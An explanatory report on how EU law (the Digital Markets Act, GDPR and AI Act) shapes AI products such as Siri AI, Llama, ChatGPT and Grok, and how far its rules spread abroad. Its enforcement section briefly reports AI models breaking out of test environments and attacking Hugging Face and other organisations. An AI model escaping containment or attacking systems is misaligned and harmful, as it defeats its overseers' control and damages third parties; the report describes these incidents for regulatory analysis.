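### Siri AI and the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law for the largest technology platforms, known as gatekeepers. Under Article 6(7), a gatekeeper that controls an operating system must let other companies' products use the same hardware and software features as its own, free of charge. Under this interoperability duty, if Apple's assistant can read a user's messages and order a taxi in another app, a rival assistant must be able to do so too. The gatekeeper may take measures to protect the system's security, but only if they are strictly necessary and proportionate. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, according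 to PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault*.

On 8 June 2026, Apple presented Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant, and announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* that people in the EU would not get it on iPhones or iPads. Apple objected to what it called the Commission's extreme interpretation of the DMA. Apple said this interpretation would let any AI system read and send a user's messages, make purchases, open files and act in other apps without the user watching. Security researchers had already shown that attackers can hijack such systems to steal passwords and photos.

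Apple had proposed a "Trusted System Agent", software that would stand between rival assistants and the device. It wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU and phase in the agent over 18 months. The Commission refused, and Apple gave no date for a European launch.

The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied the next day that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", because nothing in the DMA stops a company from introducing new products. According to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026), Regnier said Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption, during which no other assistant would have had an equal chance with iPhone users. Neowin's *EU Commission explains why Siri AI isn't launching in the EU* reports that the Commission also said Apple "did not develop proposals for DMA compliant interoperability solutions".

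Apple and the Commission both describe the same 18-month period, in which Siri AI would have been available while rivals waited for full access. Apple calls this a gradual rollout, and the Commission calls it an exemption. Regnier is right that the DMA doesn't ban Siri AI, but it does attach a condition to launching it, which Apple was unwilling to meet straight away.

Apple still planned to offer Siri AI in the EU on Macs and on its Vision Pro headset. Mayo (2026), in *The new Siri won't be available on iPhones in the EU*, explains that these devices are not under the same gatekeeper requirements. The GDPR and the AI Act apply to Macs and iPhones alike, so neither law can easily explain why the Mac gets the assistant but the iPhone doesn't. This comparison is unusually clean because the company, the country and often the customer are the same, and it points strongly to the DMA. The Apple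 Watch fits this explanation too, since its EU users miss out only because Siri AI on the watch needs a paired iPhone that also has it.

The comparison is less helpful for judging Apple's motives. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* argues that Apple's security case is a little unconvincing, because the Mac is a fairly open system on which dozens of outside apps may already have similar access. Gadget Hacks points out that Apple has not explained the difference. Apple could answer that people carry their phones everywhere and keep more private material on them. It could also answer that it decides for itself what to open to rivals on the Mac.

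### How Apple splits its products

Apple separates the versions at the last possible stage, by checking details such as where a user's account is registered or where the device was bought. People whose Apple account is registered in the EU could not try Siri AI in the public beta of iOS 27, the new iPhone software, according to BGR's *How To Get Siri AI In The iOS 27 Public Beta*. Apple Intelligence, the company's wider set of AI features, doesn't work on devices bought in mainland China. On devices bought elsewhere, it stops working if the user is in mainland China and has an account registered there. With such checks in place, withholding Siri AI from the EU probably required almost no extra engineering.

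Apple offered its Trusted System Agent only for devices in the EU. If the Commission had accepted the plan, rival assistants would have gained new access to iPhones there but not elsewhere. Apple had prepared a similar split before. According to AppleInsider's *iOS 26.2 may let EU users shift from Siri*, code in a test version suggested that EU users would be able to replace Siri with another company's assistant. The DMA was therefore unlikely to spread through Apple's own choices, whether or not Siri AI came to Europe. In the earlier cost comparison, *D* was close to zero. *L* was probably large, because opening the iPhone to rivals everywhere could lose Apple customers and, by its own account, weaken security.

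The size of the European market also mattered less than Bradford's theory would suggest. Apple kept selling iPhones in the EU, so it gave up only the extra sales that Siri AI would have brought there, not all its European sales. PhoneArena puts those at nearly 27% of Apple's total, though Apple's European figure includes countries outside the EU. The lost sales may have been modest at first. Siri AI started in English, and Apple planned to add five languages in October, according to Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish*. Many people in Germany, Italy or Poland would have had to use a foreign language.

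Siri AI came out elsewhere on 14 September 2026, and more languages followed on 26 October. Apple's newsroom headlines up to 13 November include no launch on iPhones or iPads in the EU, so the assistant was probably still missing there. Other new Apple Intelligence features, including photo editing, image generation and browsing tools, work on European iPhones and iPads. Apple is thus withholding one product that competes directly with other companies' assistants, rather than AI in general.

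### Apple's earlier delays and Google's deadline

Some of Apple's earlier delays ended without any change in the law. Apple Intelligence arrived in the United States in October 2024 and on European iPhones in April 2025 (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). Macs in the EU got it earlier, according to Android Authority, so Apple made the same distinction between devices that time. Apple also delayed live translation through AirPods in the EU, then released it there at the end of 2025.

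Apple withheld other features from the EU for longer. In September 2025, Apple (2025) said that it had found no secure way to open iPhone Mirroring, which lets users view and control their phone from a computer, to other companies' devices. It had also delayed two Maps functions that store the places a user visits. None of these functions needs a large AI model. The DMA can hold back AI features and map features for the same reason, because Apple would have to share them.

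Google's Android is under the same interoperability duty. The Commission opened proceedings in January 2026 to specify what Google must do for rival AI services, and it published draft measures in April. Those measures were still under discussion when Apple made its announcement (Bruegel, 2026). The European Commission says its final decision, adopted on 16 July, covers 11 Android features. Users will begin to benefit in July 2027, according to Cyprus Mail's *European Commission imposes new binding rules on Google* (2026).

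The decision supports part of Apple's argument. Google has about a year to make the changes, not far from the 18 months Apple wanted, and its own assistant, Gemini, stays on European phones in the meantime. The Commission also softened its draft. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) reports that the final version classes five features as restricted and lets Google run a certification scheme for companies that want to use them. The Commission evidently accepted that access to some functions is risky enough to justify checks by the gatekeeper.

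Google has a binding list of measures with dates, whereas Apple was asking to launch a new product first and open it to rivals later. If regulators always agreed to that, a gatekeeper could get a long head start with every new feature.

### Meta's licence for Llama

In July 2024 Meta, which makes the open-weight Llama models, told the news site Axios that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. It cited the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment".

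The exclusion appeared two months later in the terms for Llama 3.2. Meta did not license the multimodal models to individuals who live in the EU or to companies whose principal place of business is there, but it made an exception for end users of products that contain the models. A start-up in Berlin therefore could not build on the models under the licence, but people in Berlin could use an American company's app that did. Reports that Meta had withheld the models from European "users" omit this distinction. The exclusion did not apply to the smaller text-only models released at the same time.

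This regional split comes even later in the process than Apple's, because Meta offered everyone the same parameters and changed only who had permission to use them. A legal restriction is almost the only regional control that works for an open-weight model, so Meta had few alternatives. Such a restriction takes almost no effort to write, but it is hard to enforce against someone who gets a copy from a third party.

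No regulator had banned the models. Meta's dispute at the time was over the GDPR. In June 2024, the Irish data protection authority, Meta's lead regulator in the EU, asked it to pause a plan to train AI on European adults' public posts, and Meta did so. Axios reported that Meta's objection concerned this use of data, not the AI Act, and that Meta intended to release the model in the UK, which had kept a nearly identical data protection law after leaving the EU. Meta said it saw less uncertainty in the UK.

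The British comparison is similar to the one with Apple's Macs. If the text of the GDPR had been the obstacle, Meta would presumably have stayed out of Britain too. It apparently expected British regulators to apply similar wording more predictably. Meta may also have wanted to pressure Brussels, where it was campaigning for looser rules at the time, and the comparison can't rule that out.

Meta later settled part of the dispute over data. It announced in April 2025 that it would start training on Europeans' public posts, and a court in Cologne refused to stop it the following month. But the terms for Llama 4, also released in April, contained the same exclusion. The initial Llama 4 models were all multimodal, so the clause now covered the whole family and not just the larger models. In July, Meta also refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The exclusion therefore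 outlasted the pause that had accompanied it, which suggests either that Meta had further legal worries or that it saw little to gain from European developers.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used the GDPR to order OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal ground for collecting so much of it to train its models, gave out false information about people and did not check users' ages. OpenAI had no European subsidiary responsible for the data at the time, so the Garante could act without waiting for another country's regulator to take the lead.

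OpenAI responded by blocking visitors with Italian internet addresses from ChatGPT. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the ban and found a marked rise in the use of tools for getting around such blocks. They also found that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. A block by location can therefore satisfy a regulator even though many determined users get past it.

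The Garante set conditions in April, and OpenAI reopened the service on 28 April. Its changes had different territorial limits:

- **Worldwide:** Three days before the reopening, OpenAI gave all ChatGPT users a switch that turned off their chat history and kept those conversations out of training. It also published more information on how it used personal data for training, which anyone could read.
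- **Europe:** OpenAI offered people a form to object to the use of their data for training. The Garante reported that this right extended to Europeans who had never used ChatGPT.
- **Italy:** Returning users had to confirm that they were over 18, or that they were at least 13 and had a parent's consent. New users had to give their date of birth.

People in Brazil and the United States got the switch within weeks of an Italian order, which looks like a small Brussels effect. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Reuters that it came from months of earlier work, not from the order. OpenAI had a reason to say this, since it would not have wanted to encourage other regulators, but large business customers were also asking for control over their data. The order may have affected when OpenAI released the switch more than whether it did, though nobody outside the company can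 check this.

The age check is easier to interpret. OpenAI could have asked everyone for a date of birth with very little engineering work, but each extra step at sign-up leads some people to give up. *L* was therefore larger than *D*, and OpenAI limited the check to Italy.

OpenAI did not retrain its model for Italy. When the Garante asked for a way to correct false statements about people, OpenAI replied that this was technically impossible for the time being and offered to delete the information instead. Correcting what the model had learned about someone would have required changing its parameters, and therefore the version everyone uses. Of the Garante's conditions, this one had the best chance of changing ChatGPT worldwide, but the Garante let the service return without it.

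### Grok's image editing

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has its own account on the social network X. Around the start of 2026, people posted requests for it to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs that others had shared. Grok posted the results as public replies.

Within days, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act, and California's attorney general opened a separate one. X first allowed only paying subscribers to send image requests to the Grok account. On 14 January it announced two further limits.

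X said it had stopped the Grok account worldwide from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, including for paying subscribers. It also said it would block users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing in places where this is illegal. This second limit also covered the version of Grok built into X.

Both limits used filters on requests and results that X could have switched on country by country, so the cost of running two versions can't explain why it applied the first limit everywhere. It probably did so because it had little to gain from keeping this kind of editing anywhere. The victims were identifiable, the results were public, and American politicians were asking Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores. Customer demand seemed to matter more than cost in Frankenreiter's study of privacy policies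 too.

The worldwide limit is also hard to credit to any one jurisdiction. Britain, California, the EU and several Asian governments were all pressing X in the same two weeks, and X might have acted because of the publicity alone. The limit on generating images is more clearly a response to law, because X made it depend on what is legal in each place.

The filters only partly worked. When Reuters reporters tested Grok after the announcement, its public account produced far fewer sexualised images, but the chatbot still made many in private, even when the reporters told it that the people shown had not consented. Worldwide restrictions can be enforced as poorly as regional ones, and in February the company's weak enforcement was still as much of a problem as the restrictions' territorial reach.

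### Cost, uncertainty or pressure

Companies that withhold a feature from a region tend to blame its law, while regulators tend to blame the companies. A company may withhold a feature because complying would cost more than the feature would earn there, because it is unsure what the law requires and prefers to wait, or because it wants to use its customers' disappointment to get the law changed.

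Each explanation implies a different time for the feature's return. A feature delayed by engineering should arrive when the work is finished, and one delayed by uncertainty should arrive soon after a regulator or court settles the question. If the company is bargaining, it should hold out until the government gives way or until waiting does it too much harm. Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones after about six months with the DMA unchanged, which fits engineering or uncertainty better than a determined attempt to change the law. The Google decision of July 2026 offers a similar test for Siri AI. It doesn't bind Apple, but it shows what the Commission will accept from a gatekeeper. If Apple was mainly waiting for clarity, it has had much of that clarity since July, although four months may be too short to build a new system based on the decision.

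The evidence for pressure comes mostly from Apple's public behavior. In September 2025, while the Commission was reviewing the DMA, Apple called for the law's repeal and described the missing features to its customers. Nicolas (2026), in *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa*, found the delay less remarkable than Apple's unusually sharp press release, in which the company tried to establish early who was to blame. Greg Joswiak, Apple's head of marketing, has denied that the delay is a punishment, according to Gadget Hacks. Tim Cook of Apple and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, held talks on 30 June. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*, reports the talks as constructive, but they did not lead to a launch.

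A company can have a real compliance problem and also use it to lobby. For Siri AI, the split between devices and the year Google received suggest that complying with the DMA takes real work. The wish to influence regulators better explains why Apple announced the delay so loudly. Meta's case rests more on uncertainty, because no authority had forbidden its models and it was ready to release them under Britain's similar law.

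Well-known cases are weak evidence of how often companies withhold or change AI features for one region. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Features You Can't Use in the EU* (2026) covers one company and one software release. A proper count would have to include the AI products that reached Europe on the first day, which make no news, and record how long the others took. It would also have to separate delays caused by law from those caused by missing languages or a shortage of computing power. Google's chatbot Bard, for instance, came to the EU in July 2023, two months after its wide release elsewhere, because the Irish regulator had asked for more information. OpenAI's video generator Sora reached the EU in February 2025, less than three months late, but OpenAI had also held it back from Britain and Switzerland, where EU law does not apply.

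## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models

Apple, Meta, OpenAI and X each treated regions differently only after training their models. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models also covers earlier stages, including the training data and the testing and security of the model. Making separate versions for different regions would cost the most at those stages, so companies are more likely to choose to apply these rules worldwide than most other rules.

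### The 2022 forecasts

The best-known forecasts of the Act's reach date from 2022, when it was still a proposal and dealt mainly with particular uses of AI. Siegmann and Anderljung thought a *de facto* Brussels effect was likely for parts of the Act, especially for the uses it classed as high-risk, which made up an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market. Among these, they singled out medical devices, some worker-management software, certain legal technology and some systems that sort people by biometric features. They thought the effect was less likely for credit scoring and government uses, where markets are more regional.

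In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022), Alex Engler expected the Act to have a limited effect outside the EU. The effect would be clear for AI inside regulated products such as cars, lifts and medical devices, because manufacturers want a single production line. But foreign companies and governments would help write the technical standards, so the EU would not set the rules alone. For AI used in hiring or education, the effect would depend on how companies built it. LinkedIn can't easily separate its European users from the rest of its network, whereas a contractor that builds a new CV-screening model for each client can follow the Act for European clients only. Engler also expected websites everywhere to start telling visitors when they are talking to a chatbot, since the notice costs almost nothing.

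The two forecasts were more alike than their headlines suggested. In a debate with Engler at the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung in November 2022, Anderljung wondered whether they agreed on everything except how to summarise it. They did disagree about foundation models, as people then called general-purpose models. Anderljung thought a Brussels effect was possible for these models and expected them to eventually need their own rules. Engler's forecast had not covered them, and Engler called the proposal then before the EU's member states "deeply confused" because it defined the models poorly and treated them as dangerous regardless of their use.

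OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks later, and the final Act of 2024 included a chapter on general-purpose models that neither forecast could have covered. The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules, which were the main subject of both forecasts, so nobody can yet check most of their predictions.

### What developers have to do

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with special rules for models that were already on the market. Under Article 53, a company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must document how it trained and tested the model, and give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The company must also explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of open-source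 models don't have to keep the documentation or provide the explanation unless the model poses a systemic risk.

The Act presumes that a model is in this top category if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a one followed by 25 zeros. The European Commission can add other models based on criteria such as their capabilities or number of users. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists the dangers the Commission has in mind, including chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The last four rows of this table show the further duties for these models under Article 55.

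| Duty | What it concerns | Could a developer confine it to the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation for regulators and business customers | paperwork | yes |
| Copyright policy | training data | only with a second model, if it changes the data |
| Public summary of training content | paperwork | no, anyone can read it |
| Evaluation, including attempts to make the model misbehave | the trained model | hardly, since the results hold everywhere |
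| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | training, fine-tuning or filters | sometimes, if a filter is enough |
| Reports of serious incidents | paperwork | yes |
| Protection against theft and attack | the stored parameters and the hardware | hardly, since one stolen copy is enough |

A developer can meet several of these duties without changing its model. Documentation and incident reports go to European officials, who must keep trade secrets confidential, so a user in Brazil gains little directly from these disclosures.

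Evaluation and security are different because *L* in the earlier cost comparison is close to zero for both duties. A developer that sells the same parameters worldwide has to test them only once, so users in Brazil get the tested model too. It would also make no sense to guard only the copies stored in European data centres.

The duty to reduce risks could change a model worldwide or only in Europe. If the Commission objected that a model gave too much help with making pathogens, the developer could retrain it, which would change it for everyone, or apply a stricter filter only to European users. Article 55 refers to risks "at Union level", so a regional filter might satisfy its wording, but it would do little against a pathogen made elsewhere with the unfiltered version.

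### Copyright and training done abroad

The copyright duty could change more for people outside Europe than the other duties do, because it concerns the first stage of development. EU law lets companies copy works for data mining unless the owner has reserved the right, for example through a machine-readable notice on a website. Article 53 requires a developer's policy to identify and respect these reservations.

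The American law firm Steptoe (2024) reads the duty as applying wherever the training took place. That scope appears only in the recital, whose legal force lawyers dispute, and not in the article itself.

The dispute matters most for American developers, many of which defend their use of copyrighted books and articles as fair use, a doctrine that doesn't depend on whether the owner has opted out. On the wide reading, such a developer has to leave opted-out works out of any model it wants to sell in Europe. If it trains only one model, Americans also get a model trained without those works. On the narrow reading, the developer may have to respect opt-outs only when it copies works in Europe.

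Even the wide reading leaves developers some leeway, because the Act requires a policy, not proof that the data contains no reserved work. Outsiders have little besides the public summary to check the policy against, and the summary describes the main sources without listing every work. But a developer that does respect reservations will probably do so everywhere, because website owners usually express them in a file listing what automated collectors should not take, and collectors in Virginia and Frankfurt see the same file.

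### Research before release

The Act does not cover most of what happens before a model reaches the market. Article 2(8), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes research, testing and development before that point, except for testing in real-world conditions. According to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this exclusion also covers research aimed at a commercial product. Article 2(6) separately excludes models made and used only for scientific research.

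A company that trains a model of any size but never sells or uses it therefore has no obligations under these rules. The Act regulates products, with some conditions on how companies make them, and doesn't limit how powerful a model anyone may train.

Pistillo (2025), who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, writes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that it is an open question whether the Act applies to a model that a company uses itself but doesn't sell. Internal use can last for months before a release, as it did with GPT-4, which OpenAI had available internally for six months. Researchers are particularly worried about companies using a model to help design and train its successors.

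The main argument for covering internal use is that a company can put an AI system "into service" by supplying it for its own use. The Act's definition refers to "own use in the Union", so it fits a developer that runs a new model in its Paris office much better than one that runs it only in San Francisco. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that when a company builds a model into its own product or service, the model normally counts as being on the market. The exception for purely internal processes doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

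Pistillo proposes that the Act should apply once a company uses a model internally, unless that use is solely for scientific research. Work done before that use would not be covered. Under this proposal, the Act would cover a model that a company uses for its own legal or personnel work. It would be less clear whether the Act covered a model used only for AI research, because the company could argue that this is scientific research. California's SB 53, by contrast, explicitly mentions internal use.

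When the Act covers a model, the developer's duties can begin during development. The EU's code of practice, which many developers have signed, calls for them to assess risks at that stage and to continue only if they judge the risks acceptable. An EU rule can therefore apply to a training run in Texas if the model is intended for Europe, but not if the developer gives up the European market.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

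The code is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with companies and other groups, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, while other developers must show it another way. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

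Some 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice, according to Kroet (2025). The list has since changed, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign and still had not done so around the start of enforcement in 2026, according to Tech Policy Press. The list doesn't include DeepSeek or Alibaba, two Chinese developers whose open-weight models Europeans can download. All of these companies have the same legal duties if they place their models on the EU market, whether or not they signed.

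xAI's choice suggests which duties developers find hard. It accepted the chapter on testing and security, which resembles what the leading developers were already doing, and objected to the copyright provisions as an overreach. Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

Signatories send the AI Office a safety framework for the company and a report on each of their most advanced models. The public may see only a summary of these, so outsiders have to rely mainly on what companies choose to publish. Pistillo cites the documents that accompanied OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, all released after the duties took effect. Each covers the model's ability to speed up or automate AI research, which the code lists as a source of systemic risk. OpenAI had already published a similar document for GPT-4 in 2023, so the newer documents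 may not be a response to the code.

Developers' record on publishing training summaries appears weaker. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, says that the Commission aimed part of its first round of official questions especially at developers that had not published a summary or had stayed out of voluntary talks. Publishing the summary is the one duty that could easily benefit people outside Europe, since they can read it too.

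### Separate, withheld and changed models

There is no well-documented case of a developer training a separate model for the EU because of these duties. Such a case could have escaped notice, because a company can fine-tune a model differently for one region without announcing it, and the Commission would not tell journalists which model versions are available in the EU (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But the costs make a separately trained model unlikely, especially as most of the duties involve testing and describing a model, not changing it.

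Meta's licence for Llama comes closest to keeping a model out of the EU, but these duties do not explain it well. Meta first excluded European developers in 2024, almost a year before the duties applied. It had just released Llama 3.1 in the EU, and by Meta's own account the largest version took 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train, well above the threshold for systemic risk. The multimodal models it then withheld were smaller. If Meta had mainly wanted to avoid the Act's heaviest duties, it would have withheld the larger model first.

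It is harder to tell whether the Act changed developers' practices worldwide, because several had safety frameworks before it applied. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the code came out a year later. CADE's *Anthropic to sign EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that when Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it would sign, it said the code matched its long-standing values. A company has reasons to say this about any rule it accepts, but the dates support Anthropic's claim, since its framework came out nearly two years before the code.

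Meta published a safety framework in February 2025 but refused to sign the code five months later, so having a framework doesn't distinguish the companies that accepted the EU's terms from one that did not. Another possible explanation for the later frameworks is that 16 companies promised several governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that they would write them.

Anticipation could still have played a part, since the EU had been negotiating rules for general-purpose models since 2022 and companies knew roughly what was coming. But companies clearly influenced the rules too. The code's safety chapter sets out what the Commission calls state-of-the-art practices, and the drafters could find many of those only at the companies they were about to regulate. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* argues that the Act's influence abroad fits the Brussels effect less well than it fits a model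 of shared learning between regulators and those they regulate.

The Act's main effect on the leading developers may be to keep them from abandoning practices they already follow. A company can weaken a voluntary framework whenever a competitor gets ahead, but if it sells in Europe, it now risks a fine for doing so. Since it tests one model for all its markets, customers elsewhere benefit too. This would be a Brussels effect, but it would be very hard to detect, because the evidence would be that companies kept running the same tests. If a developer tested its European models thoroughly and its other models carelessly, that would be good evidence against the effect.

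### Companies that mention the Act

The Thomson Reuters Foundation produced the largest set of figures on the Act's influence by examining 2,973 companies worldwide. Of those that cite the Act in their disclosures, 47% are headquartered outside the EU, according to Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*. The Foundation calls this evidence of a Brussels effect, though "not yet broad-based".

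The 47% is a share of a small group. Only 13% of the companies had a formal framework for governing their use of AI, and 53% of those, or about 205 companies, referred to the Act. Roughly 96 of the 205 were based outside the EU, which is 3% of the whole sample. About 34 of the 96 (35%) were American. The 47% is also hard to interpret without knowing how much of the sample is European. If most of the companies examined were based elsewhere, it would mean that European companies were much more likely to cite the Act, as one would expect.

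Many of the non-EU companies in Hajdari's article probably have a legal obligation to follow the Act, which applies well beyond the EU, although the article first describes them as having none. The article later explains the Act's reach and says that the American companies citing it were mostly technology and healthcare firms with a large European business. These firms may cite the Act because it applies to them, which would not be a Brussels effect.

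The data also mostly record what companies wrote about themselves, because they come from public disclosures and survey responses, as Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* explains. Frankenreiter's study of privacy policies showed that a company can write a lot without giving anyone outside Europe a new right. In the Foundation's data, companies outside the EU that cited the Act did better than European ones on measures such as having an AI strategy and board oversight. Checks on particular systems were much rarer. Only 12.4% of all companies required a person to review individual AI decisions, and Thomson Reuters reports that 72% did not assess AI's impact.

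*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a Brussels Times opinion article on the same figures, is optimistic about the Act's reach. But it concedes that the real test is whether people can find out when a company is using AI on them and challenge the result, rather than mentions in company policies. Most of the companies in the sample use AI but don't build general-purpose models, so the figures provide almost no evidence about the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

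### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could only talk to developers informally (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and restrict their access to the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit responsible had 36 people when the powers began (The Next Web, *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*). That is a small staff for supervising companies with thousands of engineers, which is relevant to Bradford's condition of regulatory capacity.

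The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. TIC's en la Web reports more than thirty recipients. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began.

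According to a Euronews report recounted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the companies voluntarily handed over some documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Among other things, the Commission asked developers whether they run their models in environments that the models can't break out of. It also asked about outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

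On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. As of 6 December, it had not announced a formal investigation of either company.

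It is uncertain whether the Act covers the incidents. Lawyers who doubt it point out that both happened during testing, which the research exemption places outside the Act. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption applies only to work done before a model reaches the market, so coverage may depend largely on whether the models were already on sale. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which might help the Commission, although that exception fits a planned trial better than an accidental escape.

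If the Commission's view prevails, the Act will influence how American companies contain their models during tests in the United States. A developer is unlikely to build a secure test environment for models it will sell in Europe and a weaker one for its other models, especially since it may not have decided yet where to sell them. If the lawyers are right, the duties will apply mainly at release, and a developer could keep testing as before.

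The Commission's strongest power doesn't extend beyond the EU in the same way. Its spokesman Regnier said in September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

Cornelißen, who quotes the remark, notes that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents. A recall would take the model off the European market, but the developer could keep selling it elsewhere.

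## How far other governments have copied the AI Act

Governments outside Europe can also pass rules like the AI Act's themselves. This *de jure* Brussels effect doesn't depend on what companies find cheap. A Brazilian version of the Act would bind a developer in São Paulo that sells nothing in Europe. So far, few governments have passed anything close to the Act. Most governments that borrowed from it took the idea of sorting AI by risk but left out most of the checks and penalties.

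### Four routes for copying a law

Siegmann and Anderljung describe four ways an EU law can lead to a similar law elsewhere. In the simplest, a government with a similar problem uses the EU's text as a blueprint for its own law. This is more likely if the EU legislated first and promotes its law abroad. Political scientists call it learning when a government waits to see whether a law works before copying it, and imitation when it copies the law before anyone knows. Copying the AI Act's high-risk rules today would be imitation, because those rules do not yet apply in the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the blueprint route would matter most. They pointed to the ethics guidelines of an EU expert group, which strongly influenced the AI principles that 42 countries signed at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

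The second route is through international bodies. The EU has long had influence in the International Organization for Standardization, but the United States and China now see AI standards as a security matter and compete harder to shape them. The EU also tried to shape the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights. *The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) describes draft instructions for the European Commission to seek a risk-based treaty fully compatible with the Act. The final treaty, which opened for signature in September 2024, sets out broad principles without the Act's risk classes or list of high-risk uses. A country can therefore join without copying the Act. Switzerland plans to do so by adjusting its existing laws, according to the think tank CEPA.

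The third route is lobbying by companies that already comply. Siegmann and Anderljung expected AI companies to try it, because a few large firms can easily coordinate. After the GDPR took effect, the heads of Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft all called for a similar American law, though public statements don't show what their lobbyists asked for. Much of the visible lobbying over the AI Act has opposed it. Ben Crum's *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* reports that pressure from the US government and European companies and politicians led the Commission to consider a pause in 2025.

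Finally, the EU can offer easier trade to countries with equivalent rules. It does this for personal data, and Japan strengthened its privacy protections before the EU approved them. The AI Act has no such arrangement. A Brazilian company must meet the Act's requirements to sell a high-risk system in Europe regardless of Brazilian law, so Brazil would gain little market access by copying the Act. Norway is incorporating the Act into its own law, but it belongs to the EU's single market and adopts most of that market's rules.

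### Six jurisdictions compared

| Jurisdiction | Status | Similar to the AI Act | Missing or much weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | in force since January 2026 | duties for "high-impact" uses and the largest models, labels for AI content | bans, compulsory outside audits, large fines |
| Vietnam | in force since March 2026 | risk classes, checks on high-risk systems, labels | fines set as a share of turnover |
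| Japan | in force since 2025 | one general law on AI | risk classes, detailed duties, fines |
| Brazil | passed by the Senate in 2024, still awaiting a lower-house vote in June 2026 | bans, high-risk class, duties for large models | product certification, fines on the EU's scale |
| Canada | general bill lapsed in January 2025, chatbot bill introduced in June 2026 | lapsed bill: duties for "high-impact" systems, large fines | new bill: general rules for high-risk uses |
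| Colorado | 2024 law replaced in May 2026 before it took effect | 2024 law: duties for developers and users of high-risk systems | bans, duties for large models |

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, less than five months after the EU's AI Act entered into force. Companies that offer AI for high-impact uses, such as healthcare or lending, must manage risks, explain results, arrange human oversight and keep records. These duties resemble a short version of the EU's high-risk requirements. Siegmann and Anderljung had expected governments to copy those requirements more readily than the EU Act's overall structure, because any government that singles out risky systems has to decide what the makers of those systems must do.

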